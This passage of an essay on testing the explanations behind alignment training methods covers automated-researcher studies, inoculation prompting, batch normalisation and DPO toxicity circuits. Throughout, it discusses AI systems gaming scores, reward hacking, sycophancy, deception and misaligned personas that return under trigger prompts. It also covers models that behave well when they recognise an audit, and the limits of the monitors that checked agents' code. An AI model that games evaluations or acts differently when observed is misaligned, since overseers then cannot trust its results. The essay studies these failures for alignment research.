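The mini-paper's rationale is that earlier training rewarded models for agreeing. It argues that examples of firmness alone would only give a model something to copy, whereas this method also reduces the model's own tendency to give in. It predicts that the model will learn a "general disposition" to maintain positions supported by evidence, and that this disposition will carry over to new topics.

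This account describes the training signal and the behaviour it should produce quite clearly. But the mini-paper has only a phrase for the internal change, so Machamer, Darden and Craver would call the account a sketch. The signal also fits a less attractive account, in which the model learns to keep its first answer whether or not it was right. The published example describes no step for checking first answers, which will often be wrong in a small model, and the formula doesn't depend on whether they are true. If the data include cases in which the model was wrong and the user was right, training also rewards the model for keeping its wrong answer.

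Someone could tell the two accounts apart by having users correct the model's real mistakes and checking whether it accepts the corrections. A benchmark on which the user is always wrong couldn't distinguish them.

The best method for deception, which closed 82% of the gap, has a more specific explanation. Its training data includes matched pairs of prompts. In one prompt, the model continues a text that contains a false statement, such as the wrong capital for a country, and is rewarded for correcting the mistake. In the other, the statement is true, and the model is rewarded for simply continuing. The mini-paper argues that because the prompts are otherwise identical, the model has to respond to whether the statement is true.

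This design rules out one bad solution, which is to contradict every statement. But true and false statements also differ in wording, and the planted facts came from fixed lists of about 50 well-known items. A model might learn to correct statements that sound unfamiliar, or just memorise the lists. Common misconceptions would be a good test because they sound familiar, provided the tester first confirms that the model knows they are false. The study doesn't report such a test.

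### What the monitors checked

Two monitors had to approve each method before it could run. One read the code to check that the method didn't use benchmark data or answers from a more capable model. The other compared the code with the mini-paper, and rejected the method if the code did something materially different or if the mini-paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work.

These checks establish only that the mini-paper describes the procedure accurately. That is useful, because a false description would make any discussion of the mechanism pointless. In the sycophancy example, the monitor could confirm that the preferred continuation keeps to the first answer and that β is 0.1. But the code would be the same whether training taught a general respect for evidence or stubbornness, so the monitor couldn't tell from the code which one the model would learn.

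The explanations also played no part in choosing the winners, so a false explanation did not hurt a method's chances. A leaderboard ranked the methods by score. For the audits and tests on larger models, Chen and colleagues picked whichever leading method did best on the held-out benchmark.

Freezing an explanation is most useful if someone later compares it with the results. The study contains the figures for at least one such comparison. The mini-paper on deception says the method includes examples to preserve the model's ability to follow detailed instructions, and predicts that it will work "without a capability tax". But the best deception method's score on a benchmark of such instructions fell by roughly 10 points.

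The rule against losing capability allowed this, because with only 200 test prompts a fall of that size could be due to chance. But the same score fell for the best methods on all ten failures, so chance seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Chen and colleagues report these falls and say that the rule excludes only a collapse in ability. They don't discuss what the falls imply for the mini-paper's prediction.

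A lower-scoring method can also have a better-supported explanation. The best human idea for deception scored lower than the agents' method, though the two were similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The human author argued that pressure stops the model from expressing what it knows, and cited an experiment on the same model. When researchers copied internal activity from a run without pressure into a run with pressure, the model's resistance to pressure rose from 49% to 86%. This is direct evidence for one link in this explanation.

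### Which part of the method did the work

Chen and colleagues did test one general claim about how the methods work. They wanted to know whether improvements in sycophancy came from better data or from a better training objective, so they repeated the search with restrictions on what the agents could change. This table gives the best result from each search:

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
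|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

In self-distillation, the model learns to match the response probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. For example, the copy might see only the question, while the model in training also sees the user's opinion. Most methods in the unrestricted search also used activation steering, which directly adjusts a model's internal activity as it runs. The agents typically used this to make the copy less sycophantic, so that the model in training had better answers to learn from.

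Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective mattered more than the data, but the scores for individual benchmarks suggest that the more elaborate objectives mattered most for social sycophancy. Ordinary fine-tuning closed only about 1% of the gap on a test of social sycophancy, but about 40% on a benchmark that tests whether a model's feedback is sycophantic. Its total was still very low because the scores were combined with a geometric mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply.

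Each search ran only once, on one model and one failure, and Chen and colleagues call the result a case study. They didn't run the held-out benchmark or the audits on these methods. The experiment gives some evidence about which ingredients raise the score, but it doesn't show what they change in the model. Self-distillation might remove the influence of the user's opinion everywhere, as in account A of the flattery example, or only in situations that resemble the training data, as in account B.

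### Whether scores are enough for well-defined problems

One response is that none of this matters if the problem is well defined. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), an earlier version of the August study, says that for these failures "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version says more cautiously that benchmarks and evaluations chosen in advance decide whether a fix works, and its title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

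There is a good case for this position. Agents can test 150 methods in two days, and people would need much longer to examine 150 explanations, which they might misjudge anyway. Developers can often find out whether a method works on a larger model by trying it. In the April study, an ordinary measurement showed that EM Posterior didn't help in production. Knowing the scope condition could have saved effort and suggested what to fix, but the researchers didn't need it to see that the method had failed.

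Wen and colleagues think that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting. The August study shows why such evaluations matter. When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse by 12% on the other. This is close to a real case of account B. If the agents' search followed the study's normal rules, the winning method also had an accurate, frozen mini-paper.

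Using several benchmarks evidently helps a great deal, since the methods from the main searches did generalise. But a higher score still isn't a reliable sign of a better method. In audits for deception, where lower numbers are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may be unable to improve further, or that the gains may continue too slowly to see in four methods. They haven't run the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations.

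Another search was limited to methods that an AI judge considered novel. The winning method for sycophancy had a higher benchmark score than the original winner, but in the audits it was barely better than the untrained model. The audits revealed a weakness that the benchmarks missed, so one can still argue that the solution is more outcome measures.

However, someone has to know which outcomes to measure. When Chen and colleagues scored larger models on ten kinds of behaviour at once, they realised that a model could look safer by refusing more requests, producing nonsense or recognising the audit, so they added a check for each. On one model, the highest-scoring method got 48 points but was disqualified for refusing too many harmless requests, and the best permitted method got 22. Each check tests for an alternative explanation of a high score that the researchers had thought of. The check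 for recognising the audit is probably the weakest, because it relied on the model revealing its awareness in what it said.

Choosing a held-out benchmark also required a view about mechanism. Chen and colleagues wanted one that tested the same cause of failure in a different setting. They point out that a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies because someone tells it to may need different fixes. A developer who was wrong about the cause could choose an irrelevant benchmark and so reject a good method or accept a bad one.

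In the April study, an agent working on maths problems noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, and used that instead of the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues say that high-scoring methods which exploited such patterns also did well on the out-of-distribution test, because its new questions contained the patterns too. The researchers wanted methods that learned from a weak teacher, so they disqualified these because of how they worked, despite their high scores. Anthropic therefore says that people will need to inspect automated researchers' methods as well as their results.

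Scores can be enough to show that a method reduces a known failure under conditions like those tested, if developers have ruled out the obvious ways to cheat. An automated researcher that cheaply achieved this for ten failures would be very useful, but developers also need to know things that these scores don't show. For example, Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

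Many research problems also lack a clear score. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* cites Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who co-wrote a study in which AI agents failed to do open-ended research on their own. The agents gave up promising ideas too early and neglected outside feedback. The study assessed only two papers by agents, and its authors acknowledge that its design was partly subjective.

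## Testing the account by experiment

The agents in Anthropic's August study had to write down why a method should work before they ran it, but hardly anyone tested whether the explanation was true. One way to test an explanation is to work out what else would happen if it were true, then run an experiment to see whether it does.

### Experiments on the flattery method

In the flattery example, the user's opinion stopped influencing the model's answers either everywhere (account A) or only in the training format (account B).

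An obvious experiment is to remove a step that is important in both accounts, the coin toss that decides whether the user is right. Researchers could train a second model on questions where the user is always right. Copying the user's answer would then score 100%, so the model should flatter people as much as before. If it flatters them less, both accounts are wrong about the training signal.

Researchers could also vary the strength of the cause. If users are wrong in a fraction *w* of the questions, a model that copies the user scores 1 − *w*, while a model that answers from its own knowledge scores 95%. Copying is the better strategy until *w* passes 5%, so flattery should start to fall around that point. The change would probably be gradual, since a model could copy the user when it is unsure and otherwise rely on its own knowledge. Predicting even a rough threshold is a more demanding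 test of the account than predicting only that flattery will fall.

A control keeps everything except the claimed cause, as a placebo does. Here, researchers could train a model on the same questions, answers and format, but delete the sentence that states the user's opinion. This training couldn't teach the model to ignore the user's opinion, so if it also cut flattery on the benchmark from 60% to 5%, the real cause might be practice at answering two-option questions.

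None of these experiments separates A from B, because the two accounts agree about the signal. To separate them, researchers have to change the format, or test the model outside it:

| Experiment | If account A is true | If account B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the fixed format by training on many formats, then measure flattery in ordinary conversation | The new model does about as well as the original | The new model does much better than the original |
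| Train separate models on 1, 10 and 100 formats, and measure the same thing | Flattery is low in all three | Flattery falls as the number of formats rises |
| Give the trained model the same question and the same mistaken opinion, but change the layout | The answer stays the same | The model gives in more often |
| Have an electrician correct the model about the wiring in a building they work on | The model gives the correction less weight than before training | The model gives it as much weight as before |

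The last experiment tests for a failure that account A predicts. If opinions have lost their influence everywhere, as A claims, the model should also ignore the opinions of people who know the subject. Finding this failure would be better evidence for A than another good score, because few other explanations predict it.

Researchers should also record numerical predictions before they see the results. For example, account A might predict a flattery rate below 10% in ordinary conversation, and account B a rate above 50%. If the result is 25%, neither account is quite right. Without those numbers, a supporter of A could call 25% a success. The frozen mini-papers fixed the agents' explanations in advance, but it's unclear what result would refute a prediction such as a "general disposition" to respect evidence.

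### Batch normalisation

The case of batch normalisation, a technique for training neural networks faster, shows how much one such experiment can reveal. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced the technique in 2015. Each layer of a network takes the previous layer's output as its input, so when training adjusts the early layers, the inputs to the later layers change and those layers have to keep adapting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this change in inputs internal covariate shift. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values over a small batch of examples to have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies a scale and an offset that the network learns during training.

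By 2018, batch normalisation was a default in most deep learning models. The most widely accepted explanation for its success was that it makes the inputs to each layer more stable, and that stable inputs make training faster. But Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, found little concrete evidence for this explanation.

The experiment compared three versions of an image classifier: one without batch normalisation, one with it, and one with random noise added straight after each normalisation step. The noise had a non-zero mean and a variance other than 1, and its distribution changed at every training step. It was designed to destroy the input stability that was supposed to explain why batch normalisation helps. The noisy network's inputs were even less stable than those of the network without batch normalisation, yet it trained much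 better than that network and almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation. The same amount of noise stopped the network without batch normalisation from training at all, which shows that the noise was strong enough to matter.

A defender of the original explanation could reply that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure. Santurkar and colleagues therefore tried a second definition. Training adjusts each layer using a gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the error changes as the layer's parameters change. Let *G* be a layer's gradient, and *G′* its gradient after the earlier layers have updated. The shift is then

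‖*G* − *G′*‖

which measures how far the layer's task has moved. Networks with batch normalisation had about as much of this shift as those without, or more. In a simplified network of 25 linear layers, the version without batch normalisation had almost none, while in the version with it, *G* and *G′* were almost uncorrelated. So the first link was doubtful as well as the second.

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation works by making the error change more smoothly as the parameters change. A large training step is risky if the gradient might point somewhere quite different by the end of it. They measured how much the gradient changed along a step, and found a difference of close to two orders of magnitude between networks with and without batch normalisation. They also proved a bound on the gradient with respect to a layer's outputs:

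(gradient with normalisation)² ≤ (γ² ÷ σ²) × [(gradient without)² − two terms that are never negative]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the layer's outputs over the batch, and γ is the learned scale. If γ is smaller than σ, the gradient has to shrink.

Later writers have mostly built on this explanation. The survey *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) includes a similar result, but says the reduction can be considerable "in certain situations", such as when γ is smaller than σ. The thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) notes that several works dispute the original explanation. One suggests that the smoothing occurs because batch normalisation makes networks with shortcuts between layers rely on their shorter paths early in training.

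The evidence against the old explanation is stronger than the evidence for the new one. Santurkar and colleagues showed that other kinds of normalisation also gave smoother training and similar performance, even though they made the inputs less stable. This supports the smoothness account, but smoothness and good training always occurred together. An experiment as direct as the one with noise would keep the normalisation, remove the smoothness, and test whether training slowed.

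So a method can work very well while the reason its inventors gave for it is wrong. Engineers lost little by believing the wrong reason, because they could measure the speed of training directly. A wrong reason would matter more for an alignment method, because developers want to use the reason to predict behaviour they can't measure. The method's success would give them little assurance that those predictions were right.

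### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is an alignment training method whose stated mechanism several teams have tested. Two teams found the method independently and published it in October 2025. It is used when training data teaches something useful together with something harmful. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the harmful behaviour, fine-tunes the model, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

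Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated this on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

They also applied it to emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated this, and the model still learned to write insecure code.

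The proposed mechanism is that the instruction makes the training data less surprising to the model. Fine-tuning penalises a model by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the training response. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, so the penalty is 4.6. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises that probability to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.1. Training then puts little pressure on the model to change its general tendency to speak Spanish.

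Anthropic tried inoculation prompting at a much larger scale. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in production reinforcement learning. The misalignment came from reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Anthropic said it had begun using the method to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that models learn from their original training text to associate reward hacking with misalignment, and that the prompt interrupts this association. This differs from the explanation based on surprise, which should apply equally to Spanish.

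### Experiments on the stated mechanism

If the method works by making a trait less surprising, only prompts that bring out the trait should work. Tan and colleagues tested this with two prompts. One told the model that its code often had a subtle error. The other, a placebo, kept most of the wording but didn't mention errors. Only the first prompt reduced emergent misalignment.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues created the association themselves by training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then used these sentences as inoculation prompts, although neither mentions Spanish or capitals. "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect in the expected direction. This is good evidence that a prompt's effect depends on what it leads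 the model to expect, though they can't explain why the two names differed.

In the other October paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) compared how strongly each prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training with how well it later worked as an inoculation. The correlations were 0.57 for reward hacking, 0.57 for sycophancy, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The comparisons also included neutral and unrelated prompts, so part of each correlation may reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant instructions.

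Their sycophancy experiment resembles the flattery method without the coin toss. They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on maths problems where the user always proposed a correct solution and the model always agreed. This taught it to agree with wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced the problem, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. The stated mechanism doesn't explain why three instructions that brought out a lot of sycophancy before training worked poorly as inoculations.

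A more serious exception was the base version of Qwen 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. None of the inoculation prompts made it hack its coding tasks, but training with them still reduced hacking. The prompts may have made the hacked answers more probable, but not probable enough to appear. If not, something else caused the improvement.

Wichers and colleagues also used the prompts on data with no bad behaviour in it. This caused no significant loss of performance on the tasks themselves, although one might expect it to teach a model to ignore instructions. A separate test of instruction following did get worse in one of two settings. In a LessWrong discussion, *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a member of the project said this result had changed their view of the mechanism. The original theory was that the model remained obedient because the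 instructions matched the rewarded behaviour. Their new guess was that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training would not strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

### A rival explanation

The model might also have learned the bad behaviour, but only for prompts like those in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalisation. It is much the same as account B, and it could happen with any fixed prompt, even one that doesn't describe the behaviour.

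To test this, they repeated and extended seven earlier experiments. In several, training with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, such as a fact about the planet Venus, also weakened traits once the sentence was removed. When they reworded the inoculation prompt many times during training, so that the model couldn't rely on a single phrase, the desired trait often came back, but so did the unwanted one. One would expect this if part of the benefit came from conditionalisation. They still believe that when inoculation works well, most of the effect is genuine. They mostly used small models, with one training run per condition.

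Dubiński and colleagues tested the most worrying prediction of the rival explanation, that the behaviour would return when a prompt resembled the training prompt. They used a dataset that makes GPT-4.1 take on the persona of Adolf Hitler when questions have a certain format, and trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona normally appeared in 31% of answers to "What is your name?". It almost disappeared after inoculation, but appeared in nearly 100% of answers when the training prompt was restored. It also appeared quite often with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only for very similar prompts, so the size of this problem varies a great deal.

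Tan and colleagues had already seen signs of this. They found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in an inoculated model, and suggested that such models might learn to express a trait only when something triggers it.

Other work found similar triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea at an earlier stage of training, with an invented word as the cue. Including the cue raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training, and from 0.17 to 0.37 on others. Negating the prompt often didn't prevent this. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible reason why such prompts work. The prompts that brought the behaviour back tended to put the model in an internal state like the one in training, and this similarity predicted the behaviour's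 return better than similar wording or meaning did. The evidence is only a correlation, from two behaviours in one family of models.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, provide some evidence for the original mechanism. Instead of using a prompt, they trained a small add-on to the network, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted trait. With this adapter attached and frozen, they trained a second one on the mixed data, then discarded the first. If the method works by supplying the trait during training, this should also work, and it did. It even worked for traits that prompts couldn't bring out, such as writing in a cipher the model didn't know. The simplest version also produced far fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did. Learning to rely on a phrase therefore can't be the whole explanation, though a network could also learn to rely on the adapter.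 The advantage over other methods is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide.

Riché and colleagues also point out that an intervention can look successful because it stops the model from learning anything. They therefore checked whether the model still learned a desired trait, such as answering in French. This is a useful control for any method meant to remove one effect of training and keep another.

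These experiments support a limited version of the claim. Bringing out a trait during training seems to reduce how much of it the model shows by default, but doesn't reliably prevent the model from learning it. This suggests a way to improve the method. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) uses the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait, and gives clean examples a mixture of neutral, unrelated and negated prompts. This teaches the model not to misbehave when a prompt merely resembles the inoculation prompt.

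It is less clear how far the rival explanation applies to Claude. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, the model reasons in writing before it responds, then learns from its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues imitated each of these conditions separately. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own responses, misalignment under the training prompt was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on written reasoning reduced misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1%. These results may help explain Anthropic's good results, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning itself.

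### Whether these experiments are just more model tests

One could object that all these experiments involve training models and looking at their behaviour. If developers can't trust such tests to show that a method works, why should they trust them to show how it works?

The objection is partly right. Tan and colleagues compared their prompts using standard test questions for emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues then showed that a model can do well on these questions and still be misaligned when a prompt contains the right cue. So the comparison showed which prompts improved behaviour on those questions, but couldn't show whether the misalignment had gone.

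But an experiment can often answer a narrower question with an imperfect test. To approve a model on the basis of its score, a developer needs the score to be close to the truth. To compare two models, it is enough for the test to be wrong by the same amount for both:

measured difference = true difference + (error for one model − error for the other)

Suppose the true flattery rates are 60% for a model without the training and 25% for one with it. If the test understates both by 10 points, it gives 50% and 15%, and the difference of 35 points is still correct. But if training has also made the second model better at recognising the test, so that the test understates its rate by 20 points, the measured difference rises to 45 points.

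Researchers can also choose models whose relevant properties they know or can measure. Tan and colleagues knew what their model associated with Bob because they had trained it to make that association, and they could see directly whether an answer was in Spanish. Santurkar and colleagues only needed to measure how well a network trained, which doesn't require judging its intentions.

Predicting failures also helps, because a model that hides its flaws will give good results whether or not the method works, but has no obvious reason to produce the particular failure that a rival explanation predicts. Inoculated models misbehaved in response to harmless prompts that resembled the training prompt, which was hard to explain unless they had learned a trigger. A model might also misbehave because it thinks a test isn't real, but that wouldn't explain why only these prompts had the effect. So these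 experiments may be better at showing that a reassuring explanation is false than that it is true.

Experiments give less protection if the mechanism changes from one model to another. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training a model on its own responses greatly reduced triggered misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. In another, GPT-4.1 was trained on requests for insecure code for teaching purposes. It later gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of questions with a similar educational framing, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. Longer training may matter too, since Wichers and colleagues saw early signs that inoculation wears off in two of their settings. Steel's advice on extrapolation is to compare the stages most likely to differ, which would mean repeating at least some of the experiments on the model that people will use.

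They also don't protect against a model that recognises the experiment. If the model behaves well whenever it notices that researchers are studying it, the first three experiments in the flattery table could all give the results that account A predicts, even if B is true. Adding controls wouldn't help, because the model could recognise those too. Small models are less likely to notice, but their results may not hold for a large model.

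## Checking the account inside the model and by proof

Researchers can rely less on behavioral experiments by examining what a model's network computes, as Hubinger recommends. They can also try to prove that the network behaves in a certain way on every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has tried.

### Changing the network to test a claim about it

In the flattery example, account B requires a detector for the training format somewhere in the network, and account A doesn't. Finding activity in the network that rises whenever a question has that format isn't good evidence for B by itself, because a network can register many things about its input that don't affect its answer. Researchers have to change the activity and see whether the answer changes.

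As a language model processes a prompt, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, explains that many behaviours arise from parts that interact across layers, so describing the activations in isolation doesn't explain them. Researchers therefore often look for a circuit, meaning a set of connected parts that together produce the behaviour. They can test a claim about a circuit like this:

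1. They write the account as a small algorithm. For account B, it might be "if the question has the training format, answer from knowledge; otherwise, lean towards the user's opinion".
2. They state where the network stores each quantity in the algorithm. For example, they might claim that certain activations in layer 12 record whether the question has the training format.
3. They run the model on a question in the training format and on an ordinary conversation. Then they run the conversation again, but with the layer 12 activations copied from the question.
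4. They work out what the algorithm would do after the same swap. It would treat the conversation as having the training format, so the model should stop agreeing with the user.
5. They repeat this for many pairs of prompts and count how often the network does what the algorithm predicts.

This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the theory behind it is causal abstraction. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) explains that a perfect score means every possible swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Researchers usually try only a random sample of swaps.

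If account A is true, no swap of this kind should bring the flattery back. But failing to find a format detector is only weak evidence for A, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong places. They can automate the search, but if they search enough places, they may find one that fits by accident, so they should confirm the result on prompts the search didn't use.

An interchange intervention can show that a part of the network affects the answer, but the account may still omit other parts that matter. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests for this. Researchers using it first state which parts matter and what information each one carries. In all other parts, they replace the activations with activations from randomly chosen inputs. In the parts that matter, they use activations from inputs that are equivalent according to the account. If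 the account is complete, the behaviour should persist after these replacements.

When the claim is about what training changed, researchers can take the replacements from another version of the model. They start with the model from before training and insert the trained model's activations only in the parts that the account names. Suppose training cut flattery from 60% to 5%, and this partial change cuts it to 38%. The share of the effect that the account reproduces is

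(60 − 38) ÷ (60 − 5) = 40%

Something else must produce the rest, perhaps together with the named parts. This result is more useful than a pass or fail because researchers can calculate the same share for rival accounts, as they have done for a widely used training method.

### How preference optimisation reduces toxic text

The automated researchers' sycophancy method used direct preference optimisation (DPO). In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019, produce less toxic text, and then tried to find out what DPO had changed.

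This model passes information from layer to layer as a running total, a list of 1,024 numbers. Each layer has 4,096 neurons of the kind studied, and each neuron adds some amount of its own fixed list of numbers, or vector, to the total. The amount depends on the neuron's activation, which is high when the running total points in a direction the neuron responds to.

Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise toxic comments from the running total in the last layer. The probe was right 94% of the time. They then looked for neurons whose vectors resembled the probe and found that many of them made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one such vector during generation reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO reduced it to 0.208.

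DPO had hardly changed the network. The toxic neurons' vectors were almost the same as before, but their activations had fallen. Lee and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the running total away from the regions that activate these neurons. On this account, the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text and learns to bypass it.

If so, making the toxic neurons easier to activate should undo the training. Lee and colleagues multiplied the weights that control the activation of seven of these neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about what it was before the training, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before.

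This is a good test of whether the ability remained, but it doesn't show that DPO had reduced toxicity by making these neurons less active. Strongly amplifying them could make the model toxic again even if DPO had worked in some other way.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that claim more directly. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, is one of the authors. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Then they took each original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, leaving the other neurons alone. If DPO works mainly by quietening these neurons, this should produce most of its effect. The table gives the toxicity scores, along with the results for a rival account:

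| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Original model with 256 toxic neurons changed | Original model with four groups of neurons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

(The scores for GPT-2 differ from those in the earlier study partly because Yang and colleagues used another toxicity detector.)

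The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% or less in the other two models. So Lee and colleagues' explanation was incomplete even for the model they developed it on.

In Yang and colleagues' own account, DPO makes small changes to neuron activations throughout the network. The table divides neurons into four groups by whether their vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations are positive or slightly negative. DPO lowers the activations of neurons that point towards toxicity and raises those of neurons that point away. It also shifts many activations in the wrong direction, but the helpful changes outweigh the harmful ones.

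Changing the four groups of neurons reproduces 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeds it in GPT-2 and Mistral. Changing the toxic neurons reproduced much less, but the comparison is biased in favor of the new account. Yang and colleagues included a neuron only if DPO had reduced its contribution to toxicity, so changing the groups was very likely to reduce toxicity too. They left out the neurons whose contribution DPO had increased, which is probably why the effect sometimes exceeds DPO's. The groups also contain more than half of the neurons in each network, whereas the earlier account involved a few hundred at most.

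Their next experiment is more convincing because it doesn't use the trained model's activations. They selected the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe in either direction, and adjusted their activations by 1% in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the models did somewhat worse on a test of continuing ordinary text. Small, widespread changes are therefore enough to produce the effect, but the experiment doesn't show that DPO produces it in just this way.

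The new account also assumes that a single direction in the network represents toxicity. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, most neurons no longer fitted neatly into a group. A neuron might point towards one kind of toxicity and away from another. The four groups may therefore partly reflect how Yang and colleagues measured toxicity.

Both studies found that DPO suppresses toxic behaviour without removing the model's capacity for it. This matters for the persistence link because it suggests that later training or a clever prompt could bring the behaviour back. But a developer's response would depend on which account is right. Lee and colleagues ask whether developers could eliminate the toxic regions, which is an attractive idea if a few neurons account for most of the toxicity. Yang and colleagues think small disruptions anywhere in the model could bring back the harm,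 so protecting a few neurons would leave most of the network unprotected.

An assessor could ask an automated researcher for the same kind of evidence. If the researcher claims that a method works by changing certain parts of the network, it should insert only those changes into the old model and report how much of the effect appears. The assessor should also ask how the researcher chose those parts. Even so, the experiment measures the effect on a particular set of prompts, so it can't show what the inserted changes do on other prompts.

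### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Competing accounts may all pass every intervention test. Méloux and colleagues examined how often this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network to compute XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. These algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so one might expect inspecting the network to show which it uses.

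The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tried two standard ways of explaining it:

- They looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, they could assign logical operations to the neurons of each circuit in about 536 ways, all consistent with its activations.
- They started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 placements with a perfect score on interchange interventions, including some for each algorithm.

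The problem got worse in larger networks. Increasing the number of neurons per layer from two to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach, and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Fewer explanations might fit a language model than fit an XOR network, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, while an explanation of a language model has to fit a vast range of them. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations did fall, though with no clear further drop after four operations. But a larger network also has many more places where an algorithm could fit. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues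 argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models has to show why, which seems fair.

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which critics of one search method warned that an intervention might activate a normally dormant pathway, so researchers would misdescribe how the model usually works. The method's defenders answered that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model.

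For judging a training method, this answer seems right about some disagreements and wrong about others. If two explanations of the flattery method predict the same behaviour everywhere and differ only in which layer discards the user's opinion, a developer can use either. If only one includes a format detector, the developer needs to know which is true. A dormant pathway is also a serious concern, because an intervention that uses it may reduce flattery even though the training method works through a different mechanism.

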